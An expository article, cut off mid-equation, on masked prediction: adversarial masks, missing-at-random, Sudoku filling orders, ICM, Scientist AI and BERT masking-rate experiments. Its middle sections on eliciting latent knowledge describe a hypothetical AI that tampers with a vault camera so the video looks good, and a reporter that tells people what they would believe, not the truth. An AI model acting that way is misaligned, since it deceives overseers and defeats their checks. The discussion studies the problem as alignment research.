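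Masked diffusion models encounter unfamiliar masks even without an adversary, because the order in which they fill in a text determines which tokens are still masked at each step. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) proves that the same number of training texts is enough for any distribution of masks, provided that a window of nearby tokens holds nearly all the information about a gap. But the theorem requires the model to be trained on the same distribution of masks it will be used on, so it doesn't guarantee that low error on one distribution carries over to another.

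### Gaps that nobody could fill

An adversary who can read the text will soon find words to mask that no predictor can guess well, such as the result of a fair die roll. Such failures don't add to a model's excess risk, but measuring excess risk requires knowing the best possible predictor.

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied masked diffusion models on artificial data. They trained a second model for much longer and used its predictions as a stand-in for the best possible ones. Comparing the two models can reveal errors that more training removes, but not errors that both models share.

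For ordinary text, they compared one model's loss across different filling orders. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor that fills in one token at a time has the same expected total loss in every order. Their model's loss was 3.171 per token from left to right and 3.245 in random orders. The best achievable loss can't be higher than 3.171, so at least 0.074 of the random-order loss was avoidable in principle. The true excess may be much larger, because the left-to-right predictions also have errors. A tester can calculate this lower limit without knowing any true frequencies.

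### Masks that depend on the hidden value

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model has learned this probability exactly. An adversary watches the flips and hides only the tails. The model predicts heads each time and is always wrong, with a loss of 2.30 per hidden flip, compared with an average of 0.33 if the flips were hidden at random. The model is still right about the coin, but the correct prediction for a hidden flip is now tails because of how the adversary chooses which flips to hide.

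Bayes' rule gives the right answer for any rule of choosing masks. If $h$ is the hidden content, $v$ the visible content and $m$ the mask, then

$$P(h\mid v,m)=\frac{P(h\mid v)\,P(m\mid h,v)}{\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid v)\,P(m\mid h',v)}$$

If a coin landed tails 10% of the time and the adversary hid half of the tails and a tenth of the heads, a hidden flip would be tails with probability $0.05/(0.05+0.09)$, or 36%. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* uses this formula to train models on masks that depend on the text, which requires the trainer to know the masking rule.

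The term $P(m\mid h,v)$ cancels if it is the same for every possible $h$. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", a name that comes from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. For example, if people with high incomes were more likely to skip a survey's income question, an analyst who ignored this would underestimate the average income. Rubin was interested in estimating the parameters of a distribution, but the same cancellation applies to filling gaps. Sharir and colleagues prove that if pixels are missing at random, the best classifier doesn't depend on how they went missing.

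"At random" is a confusing name because the mask may depend on the text, as long as it depends only on the visible part. A rule that hides the word after every visible "the" meets this condition, while a rule that hides every surname does not. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had also used the term for two different conditions. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could occur. Rubin's version is enough to make a single question fair, but a test that averages over many texts and masks needs the broader one.

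BERT's masks meet the condition because they are chosen without using the text. An informed adversary usually violates it, because it uses the hidden token to find a position where the model's guess is wrong. Suppose the best possible predictor's top guess has a 99% chance of being right at each position of a 100-token text, independently of the other positions. Its average error is 1%, as in the earlier example, but here no better model exists. An informed adversary can still find a wrong guess in 63% of texts.

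An adversary can use the model to choose masks without looking at the hidden tokens. The training method in *Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) shows how. It starts with every token hidden, then uses the model's confidence to choose which positions to fill with their true tokens. The model trains on the positions that are still hidden, and the process repeats. Kim, Geuter and colleagues proved that, because each choice depends only on visible tokens, the best prediction for every gap is the same as under random masking. An adversary could follow the same steps but reveal whatever seems least likely to help, and stop when the model looks weakest. The same restriction matters when an adversary picks the training masks, because masks that depend on hidden tokens change what the model learns.

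Even a fully informed adversary can't change the right answer when the visible context leaves only one possible filler, because Bayes' rule gives that filler a probability of 1 under any masking rule. The lowest possible loss on such a gap is zero, so all of the model's loss there is excess loss, though the gap may still be very hard to fill.

### Gaps that take too much computation

In the text "1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027", both factors are prime. The model has to multiply if the mask hides the product, divide if it hides one factor, and factorise 2,021,027 if it hides both. In the last case, the visible number determines the answer, apart from the order of the factors. Factorising is only tedious when the primes have a few digits, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to factorise the product of two 300-digit primes. A model could multiply and divide perfectly and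 still fail when the mask hides both of those primes. The best possible predictor has unlimited computing power by definition, so its loss there is close to zero, and the model's excess loss is large.

Kim, Shah and colleagues mention a similar case, in which some tokens are a cryptographic hash of others. Hash functions are designed to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They found the example unsatisfying because real training data seldom looks like this, so they set out to show that random masks create hard problems in much more ordinary data.

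In their construction, some tokens are independent random choices and the rest are simple functions of them. In one version, which resembles a map-colouring puzzle, the random tokens are colours and each of the other tokens records whether two particular colours differ. A model that reads the colours first can easily predict the rest. If a mask hides the colours and leaves some of the comparisons visible, the model must instead find colours that fit those comparisons. The colours are unpredictable when very few comparisons are visible, and an efficient algorithm can recover them when many are. For a range in between, the visible tokens contain useful information about the colours, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

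Kim, Shah and colleagues proved that random masks at certain rates fall in the hard range with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as the texts get longer. The proof depends on a conjecture from statistical physics about when such puzzles become hard. The result applies even to an algorithm that has been given all the rules of the data, so more training would not help.

### Sudoku and the order of filling

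Their best-known experiment used Sudoku, with the empty cells as the masked positions. They trained a masked diffusion model with 6 million parameters on puzzles that can be solved with seven standard strategies, without trial and error. They then changed only the order in which the trained model filled the cells. One rule chose the cell whose most probable digit had the highest probability. Another chose the cell with the largest margin between its two most probable digits. The highest-probability rule picks a cell with probabilities of 48% and 47% over one with 45% and 5%, even though the top two digits in the first cell are almost equally probable. The margin rule picks the second cell.

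| How the model fills the grid | Ordinary puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin first | 89.49% | 49.88% |
| Next-token model taught a good order (42 million parameters) | 87.18% | 32.57% |

The harder puzzles needed strategies that were absent from the training set, or trial and error.

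A proper Sudoku has one solution, so a perfect predictor would solve it in any order. The model's failures in random order are therefore real errors that can't be explained by unpredictability or a misleading choice of mask. But they are poor evidence that it hasn't learned the rules, since the same network solves nine puzzles in ten when it starts with the cells where one digit is most clearly ahead. The puzzles also aren't intractable in the sense of the colouring proof, because ordinary computer programs solve Sudoku quickly. The network more likely fails because it has to predict each cell in a single pass, and some cells need a long chain of deductions. Scoring by whole grids also makes the gap between the two orders look wider. A model that filled each of 50 empty cells correctly 95% of the time, independently, would complete only 8% of grids.

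Later work confirmed that the order matters but did not find the margin rule to be best. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) tested a masked diffusion model of about a billion parameters on another Sudoku collection. The model solved 82.0% of puzzles with the highest-probability rule, 80.0% with the margin rule, and 76.6% with an order based on human solving logic. It solved 91.8% when a separately trained policy chose the next cell.

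*Where-to-Unmask* (2026) reports a much larger gain, but with a rule that uses the answers. LLaDA-8B, a general text model, solved 11.0% of Sudokus with the margin rule and 99.5% when the program chose cells by how far the model favoured the true digit over its strongest rival. This rule works like the coin adversary in reverse, selecting only the flips that came up heads. Even uniformly random guesses in 50 empty cells would include at least one correct digit 99.7% of the time, so a helper who knows the solution can nearly always find a cell to start with. The result shows that a successful order often exists, but not that the model could find it alone.

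Small models have also improved without such help. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) describes a model with 6.8 million parameters that can hide some of its answers again and refill them. It solved 97.5% of a set of hard Sudokus, and 85.5% when its training revealed cells in random positions instead of starting with the most confident ones. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Kim, Shah and colleagues because the puzzles came from a different collection, but a network of about the same size can evidently do far better when it has more passes and a chance to correct itself.

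Outside puzzles, a model that avoids the hard gaps can end up solving fewer problems. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a version of LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6% only when it could choose its own order. In mathematics problems, the model with a free choice tended to postpone words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can go in several directions. By the time it returned to them, the text after them had already determined which word would fit. With a single attempt, the free order was often as good or better, so the harm was to the variety of solutions. A model that chooses the order in which it fills gaps may therefore score well without being tested on its hardest decisions.

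### Conditions for a fair adversarial test

To make a test fair, researchers should first state what the adversary may see and how many masks they may try. Someone who searches a million masks will find worse failures than someone who searches ten, even if the models are equally good. Researchers should therefore compare each result with results from random masks on the same texts, and preferably with another model's results under the same search.

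The mask must not depend on the hidden tokens, unless the visible context already determines them or the model has learned the masking rule. An adversary who reveals tokens one at a time, without seeing those still hidden, meets this condition. An adversary who searches for masks that make the model guess wrong can still point to a possible weakness, but the tester should then restate the finding as a rule that uses only visible tokens and test it on new texts.

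The score should count only avoidable loss, which requires artificial data with known probabilities or gaps with a single possible answer. Some method should also be able to fill the gaps from the same visible context with a realistic amount of computation, and the model should get enough passes to carry out a comparable method. If the masks hide much more than the training masks did, the model should be compared with one trained on masks of that size, as in the digit experiment, where the 89.0% score showed how much of the failure was avoidable.

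Sudoku can meet all these conditions. An adversary could choose which cells of a completed grid to leave visible, and a standard solver could check that those cells allow only one solution. Each wrong digit would then be an avoidable error. Ordinary prose seldom determines a missing word so completely, and test designers who want gaps with one clear answer usually have to check that people can fill them.

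## Whether correct predictions show the intended concept

A model could predict masked content perfectly and still lack the intended concept. If it gave every possible filler its correct probability under every mask, it would have the joint distribution exactly right, and no masked-prediction test could find an error. But the joint distribution covers only what can appear in the data, and designers often care about something the data leave out, such as whether a statement is true or what happened out of the camera's view.

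Let $x$ be the data and $z$ the state of the world that produced them. Then

$$P(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z)$$

A perfect predictor fills a gap by comparing the probabilities of the complete examples $x$ that fit the visible context, so every masked prediction follows from $P(x)$ alone. Learning about the hidden state of the world, $z$, requires $P(z\mid x)$, which depends on how the sum $P(x)=\sum_z P(x,z)$ is divided among the values of $z$. Different divisions can give the same $P(x)$, and no choice of mask can distinguish between them.

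### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known example. An AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, so the video would look good even though the diamond was gone.

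The predictor does masked prediction with the later part of the video hidden. A trainer could also hide a corner of the picture, every tenth frame or the whole video, but the hidden content would always be video. The table shows two vaults in which the camera's pictures are equally common, assuming a faked picture looks exactly like a real one.

| What happens | Vault A | Vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera shows a diamond | 90% | 95% |
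| Diamond stolen, camera shows an empty pedestal | 5% | 5% |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a faked diamond | 5% | 0% |

In both vaults, 95% of the pictures show a diamond. When a picture shows one, the diamond is actually there 94.7% of the time in vault A and always in vault B. A model could answer every question about the pictures correctly without any evidence about which vault it was in. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses a similar pair of worlds with identical camera images, so anything that answers from the images alone must give the same answer in both.

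The SmartVault's predictor also receives the planned actions, which may contain more information than the images. Christiano and colleagues think a good predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow, since it has to work out why the camera will keep showing a diamond after a complicated series of actions. Getting that information out is difficult. They imagine adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

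Training might produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the predictor's calculations corresponds to the diamond and reports it. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. If the training examples include only situations that people understand correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. They disagree when the system finds a way to steal the diamond that people can't detect.

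### Human labels among the hidden parts

Designers can add questions and human answers to the data. Each example contains a video, the actions, a question and a person's answer, and some masks hide the answer. The best prediction for the hidden answer is the probability that the labeller wrote "yes", given everything visible. This equals the probability that the diamond is there only if the labellers' mistakes don't distort it.

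Suppose labellers judge whether a diamond is still in place in 1,000 videos, and all of them miss the 20 thefts in which the camera was tampered with. A model that correctly predicts whether the diamond is there, with 99% confidence, has an average loss of 0.10, nearly all of it from the 20 missed thefts. A model that predicts the labellers' answers with the same confidence has an average loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours predicting the labellers' answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not help.

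Random labelling mistakes do less damage than systematic ones, which make the wrong answer the more probable one. If labellers pressed the wrong button 2% of the time regardless of the video, the best prediction would give the true answer a probability of 98%, and a designer could recover it by taking the more probable answer.

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A model that imitates this viewer gets the label wrong. A model that imitates a more thorough viewer, who checks all 100, gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based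 on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants could teach the labellers more science, but the same argument applies to anything the labellers still don't understand. People might also adopt the predictor's own way of describing the world, but in the worst case nothing in that description corresponds to "diamond", and someone still has to work out the translation.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They show that a model could predict perfectly without reporting the truth, but they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

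### Why prediction might still lead to the true cause

A compact model may have to represent the real cause of what it predicts. Suppose ten cameras each show either a diamond or an empty pedestal. A table with the probability of every combination needs 1,023 numbers. If the cameras err independently, a model with one latent variable for whether the diamond is there needs only 21: one for how often it is there and two for each camera. Limits on model size and training data therefore favour the model with the latent variable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues more generally that efficient prediction has to use general structure, such as Newton's laws, rather than memorised facts.

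Liu and colleagues proved this for certain hidden Markov models, but a designer would still have to find out which of the recovered states meant "safe". A compact variable also might not match the designer's concept. If every thief left a perfect replica, "something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal" would explain what the ten cameras show with the same 21 numbers as the designer's concept.

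Masked prediction can test the concept if a theft leaves a trace in the data. Christiano and colleagues mention a case in which a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. If this happened in 1% of the thefts in the last row of the table, one video in 2,000 from vault A would reveal the theft, and the two vaults would no longer produce the same videos. A perfect predictor would have to allow for fake screens, but a model could predict almost perfectly without doing so. Giving a ripped screen a probability of one in a million would raise its average loss by only about 0.003.

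Trainers could also favour simple reporters, but this might not select a direct translator over a human simulator. A direct translator needs a dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason about what they see. The dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor calculated with individual atoms, the definition of "a person in the room" could become longer than a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. They couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of training questions would make honest reporting the strategy that needs the least computation.

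Text raises the same problem as video. In 2019, AI safety researchers debated the example of a journal article that describes a cell after some treatment and reports that, under the microscope, it appeared to be [MASK]. A model could keep getting better at filling in such blanks by learning more biology, and it could surpass human experts because the correct answer depends on the cell itself. For this to be useful, training must reward understanding beyond what people have, the model must be capable of that understanding, and people need a way to extract the knowledge. One way could be to write up an experiment that nobody has done and have the model fill in the result.

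The sceptical reply was that a model trained on text fills the blank with whatever the text would probably say. If the sentence is "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is [MASK]", the training data contain only what people have written, so the best prediction repeats that, even if the model could have worked out something better. This example supports the sceptics because the sentence depends mainly on what its author believes. The microscope report supports the other side, since it depends on what happened to the cell.

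Even when a text reports measurements, a model that predicts the text perfectly can be wrong about new experiments. Suppose a treatment works in half of all experiments, and journals publish every success but only a fifth of the failures. About 83% of the published reports will describe a success, so that is the best probability of success to predict when the result is masked in a published article, even though the probability for a new experiment is still 50%.

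One suggestion in the debate was to attach a special marker to the 50 clearest and most insightful articles and include the same marker in questions to the model. The model's answers might then be more insightful than an ordinary article. But 50 examples don't establish whether the marker stands for truth, good writing or a reputation for insight.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) does without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that a pretrained model already represents concepts such as mathematical correctness, so the trainer only has to draw them out. Their method takes a list of unlabelled claims, such as mathematics problems with proposed solutions, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. The score for a labelled set $D$ is

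$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})\;-\;I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions. The constant $\alpha$, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues call the sum "mutual predictability". It works like Besag's pseudolikelihood, with one label hidden at a time.

If mutual predictability is the only criterion, giving every claim the same label scores well, even though the labels are useless. If the model predicts each of 100 identical labels with a probability of 99%, the log probabilities sum to −1.0. A correct set of labels that the model predicts with a probability of 90% each scores only −10.5. The contradiction term blocks this solution by enforcing simple rules, such as that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

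Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, usually one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label. It may also return to a claim it labelled earlier.
3. It shows the model the other labelled claims and takes the label that the model finds more probable.
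4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score. If the set wrongly marks "5 + 5 = 8" as true, for instance, the arrival of "5 + 5 = 10" gives the algorithm a chance to correct it.
5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape from poor early choices. With the published settings, it accepts a fall of one point 90% of the time at the first step and 46% of the time at the thousandth.

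The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels, or puts them into its prompt as examples.

Wen and colleagues found that this worked as well as using the correct labels on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it beat training on crowdsourced human labels. It also reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. They then used ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched a version trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

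These results show that a model can hold information that its labellers lack. But the score would reward any property that the model recognises easily and that obeys the consistency rules, whether or not that property is truth. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, and ICM's worked substantially better as examples. They suspected that this was because ICM's labels agreed more closely with the model's understanding of the task. If so, the method recovers the model's concept, including its mistakes, and the quality of the labels depends on how closely that concept matches the one the designers intended.

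Wen and colleagues showed this limit with pairs of poems in which the preferred one, by an invented rule, always mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They concluded that ICM can only draw out concepts that are already "salient" to the model, meaning that the model readily applies them to the task.

Later work found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the original tests. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each method closed the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the task. Feeding the model's own answers back to it as examples, while enforcing logical consistency, closed 83–100%. Neither method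 searches for the highest mutual predictability, though the second may raise it indirectly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test, because its consistency rule used the correct answers. For a question about the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government, the rule forced the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to share one label, so a model that recognised one of them as wrong would label the others correctly too. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, the simple methods fell behind training on correct labels. They did not test ICM at that size.

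In a second follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested settings where something other than truth stands out. Instead of ICM, they used the less compute-intensive method of feeding answers back, along with several methods that read a model's internal activations. They took pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

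Most methods sorted political statements by party leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which had no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people need these methods most when they have no correct labels to check against.

Labels that follow the character's opinion are as consistent with each other as labels that follow the truth, so the opinion plays the same role as the camera picture. Discussing the method under the announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one researcher pointed to the important case where an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. The school mathematics problems don't test that case.

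*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability with a score that predicts each label only from earlier ones. The two scores differ by the extra help that later labels give, which is small if a few examples already make the rest easy to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute asks in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* whether consistency on limited groups of questions is enough to make a model consistent overall. Even complete consistency would not determine whether the model gives a true account of the vault or a consistent false one.

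### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

In ICM, what the labels mean depends on the model, but Scientist AI is meant to fix their meaning in advance. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed the design. The first step in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is to rewrite the training data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become plain statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim, with its source and date, because "Author A wrote X" can be true even when X is false.

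A predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that could explain the records. Whenever someone asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements. People can later ask directly whether X is true, instead of asking what someone would write.

Suppose X starts with a probability of 50%, and an author would write X 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After reading the author's claim, the predictor should raise the probability of X to 75%. If a second author checked independently and agreed, the probability should rise to 90%, but if the second author copied the first, it should stay at 75%. A model that only imitated text would not estimate the probability that X is true separately from the probability that an author would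 write it.

The calculation depends on knowing how claims relate to facts. If the model swapped the meanings of "X is true" and "X is false", it would predict the same claims equally often, but its answers would all be backwards. The data must therefore tie "is true" to the world in some other way. In this design, the measurements and proofs, which use the same wording, provide part of this link.

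The rest of Bengio and colleagues' argument depends on two premises. The first is that facts will usually be the best explanation for what people write, because a single fact can explain many claims from different sources. The second is that the structure of language will extend the distinction between facts and claims to subjects where the data contain few direct facts. The researchers present both premises as unproven and in need of testing.

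The first premise seems reasonable for claims that people can check. It is weaker for popular myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, because the texts can be explained at least as well by many people having heard the idea as by its being true. Measurements of brain activity can show whether that idea is true, but in a subject with few measurements, a shared belief and a fact could explain the same texts equally well.

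The argument also requires that nobody selects the data to mislead the predictor, and that the predictor's starting assumptions don't favour harmful conclusions. The accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They also concern the best conclusion from the available evidence, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that rewrites the data must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

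They make a separate argument that the predictor would be unlikely to develop hidden goals. Training must never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition they call "consequence-invariance". They then prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. Errors with a common cause are harder to dismiss in this way. A predictor that reported human beliefs in place of facts would make many matching errors by following one simple rule, and the theorem does not show that such predictors are rare.

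Some critics doubt that the predictor could learn causes at all. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the proposal, argues that a learner can't work out what causes what from correlations unless it makes assumptions or acts on the world. One reply was that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that such a system would only collect causal knowledge that people already had. This seems too strong, because the training data would include the results of experiments, in which somebody did act on the world. But the objection does suggest that the predictor would be less reliable about causes where nobody had run the relevant experiments.

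Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of the diamond. The system's internal calculations might hold information that it can't put into words, and the Explainer would then leave it out. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described the more limited goal of a system whose confident answers people could trust, given enough data and computing power. The system might still answer "unknown" to questions it could have settled, but people could treat that answer as a reason not to act when making safety decisions.

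That goal still requires "X is true" to keep its ordinary meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said the meanings of the latent variables could drift, which he could not completely rule out. He suggested checking them against the meanings that an ordinary language model uses. This could catch a sudden change, but an ordinary model learns from human text, so it may not distinguish what is true from what everyone believes.

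A better check would use a claim that nearly everyone once believed and that later measurements disproved. The trainer would hide those measurements and everything written after them, then ask the model for the probability that the claim was true. The earlier evidence would have to point towards the right answer, because otherwise even the best predictor would get it wrong.

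## Experiments that change what is hidden and how

Researchers also study what masked prediction teaches by training several models in the same way and changing only how the text is corrupted. They have varied what replaces the hidden words, how many words the mask covers, and whether the text makes sense. They usually judge the results by fine-tuning each model, which means training it further on labelled examples of a task, and then scoring it on that task. Many use GLUE, a collection of English tasks. In one of these, MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These scores measure how useful a model is as a starting point for other work rather than its knowledge of what the masks hid, and in several of these experiments the two don't change together.

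### What replaces the hidden word

In 2018, Devlin and colleagues tested their 80/10/10 rule by training BERT with six mixtures of [MASK], unchanged tokens and random tokens. They scored each model on MNLI and on finding names of people, places and organisations. For the names, they tried both fine-tuning BERT and freezing it to train a separate classifier on its internal vectors.

| What stands at the chosen positions | Names, BERT frozen | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI, fine-tuned |
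|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] only | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| 80% [MASK], 10% unchanged, 10% random | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| 80% [MASK], 20% unchanged | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| 80% [MASK], 20% random | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| 20% unchanged, 80% random | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| Random tokens only | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

When BERT was pretrained with [MASK] in place of every selected token, its MNLI score did not fall, but its score on named entity recognition fell by 0.9 points when the model was frozen. This fits the reason for leaving some selected tokens unchanged or replacing them with random ones, which is that [MASK] doesn't appear in the text BERT is later used on. A model can adapt to that difference during fine-tuning, but not if it is frozen.

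Without random tokens, a model could copy any ordinary word at a chosen position. But random tokens also damage the context for other gaps, because the model can mistake a stray "apple" for evidence, whereas [MASK] only marks a word as missing. Even so, adding only unchanged tokens recovered 0.7 of the 0.9 points, and adding only random tokens recovered 0.6. Practice at making predictions at positions that hold an ordinary word seems to matter more than practice at spotting false words, though the differences are small and the table gives no margins of error.

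Wettig and colleagues tested the 80/10/10 rule again in 2022, with a larger model and a masking rate of 40%. The loss on unchanged tokens was very small, so they contributed little to learning, while the loss on random tokens was slightly higher than on [MASK]. The model scored 84.5 on MNLI with [MASK] alone and 84.3 with the rule. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the scores were 91.6 and 91.2. The rule did better only on sentiment classification, by 0.2 points. These results agree with BERT's own table, but all the tests used fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the rule helps a model that people use frozen.

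Training with [MASK] has its own drawback, because the network needs some way to represent the token. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the same 5 million tokens twice, once with 15% of them masked and once intact. RoBERTa represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and they counted how many independent directions accounted for 90% of the variation among these vectors. Intact text needed fewer directions than masked text in almost every layer, and the gap was widest in the deep layers. Part of RoBERTa's capacity therefore served only [MASK] and went unused on ordinary text.

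Their proof gives a reason. When [MASK] vectors enter the network, they are nearly identical and differ only by position. By the last layer, they must be as varied as the words they stand for. The network adds this variety through attention, which lets each position draw on the others. If every [MASK] vector were only a weighted combination of the vectors for real words, repeated attention would make them increasingly alike. Some of the variety must therefore lie in directions that real words don't use. The proof ignores the parts of the network other than attention, but the measurements on RoBERTa include them.

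Meng and colleagues then gave the main network only the visible words, with no [MASK] tokens, and used a small second network, discarded after training, to predict the hidden ones. The average GLUE score rose from 85.2 to 86.1. Adding the small network while leaving [MASK] in the main one gave 85.1, so the extra parameters did not cause the gain. Replacing every [MASK] with a random word also gave 85.1, which Meng and colleagues attributed to the damaged context. The improvement is real, but it is not evidence about knowledge of hidden words, because the network scored on GLUE no longer predicts them.

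### How much to hide

BERT's 15% masking rate was a compromise, since hiding more of a text gives more predictions but leaves less context for them. Wettig and colleagues found that their large model did better at 40%, with scores rising from 84.2 to 84.5 on MNLI and from 88.0 to 89.8 on SQuAD, which asks for the passage that answers a question. At 80%, the model could hardly restore a text, with a perplexity above 1,000, but it was still a good starting point for classification. It scored 80.8 on MNLI, compared with 61.5 for a network that had no training before fine-tuning. It also kept about 90% of the 15% model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with clear losses on some constructions, such as those in which a question word belongs to a distant part of the sentence.

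One experiment separated the two effects of masking by varying the share of tokens hidden independently of the share predicted. For example, hiding 20% of the tokens in one copy of a text and a different 20% in a second copy gave predictions for 40% of the tokens, with only 20% missing at a time.

| Hidden at one time | Predicted in total | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 |
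| 20% | 20% | 84.1 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 |

Masking more text helped by giving the model more predictions to make, but hurt by removing context. Heavy masking worked for the large model because the extra predictions outweighed the lost context. Some of the gain from light masking in the last row may come from extra computation, since that setup required eight passes over each text.

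The best masking rate also depended on model size. It was 15% for a model with 51 million parameters, 20% for one with 124 million and 40% for one with 354 million. When trained for longer, the largest model did about equally well at 15% and 40%. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* that no single rate is best. High rates worked better for search tasks at every model size, but small models labelled individual words and answered questions better with low rates.

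An explanation that doesn't depend on language came from Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*. They replaced the neural network with linear regression, which predicts one hidden number from $d$ others using $n$ examples. With a masking rate of $p$, the hidden number is a training target in about $pn$ examples, and each of the other numbers stays visible with probability $1-p$. Raising $p$ therefore gives more targets and worse inputs, which is the trade-off Wettig and colleagues measured. If the inputs are unrelated to one another and $\gamma=d/n$ is larger than $p$, the error on new, complete inputs approaches

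$$1-\frac{p}{\gamma}+\frac{p\,(p+\kappa)}{(1-p)(\gamma-p)}$$

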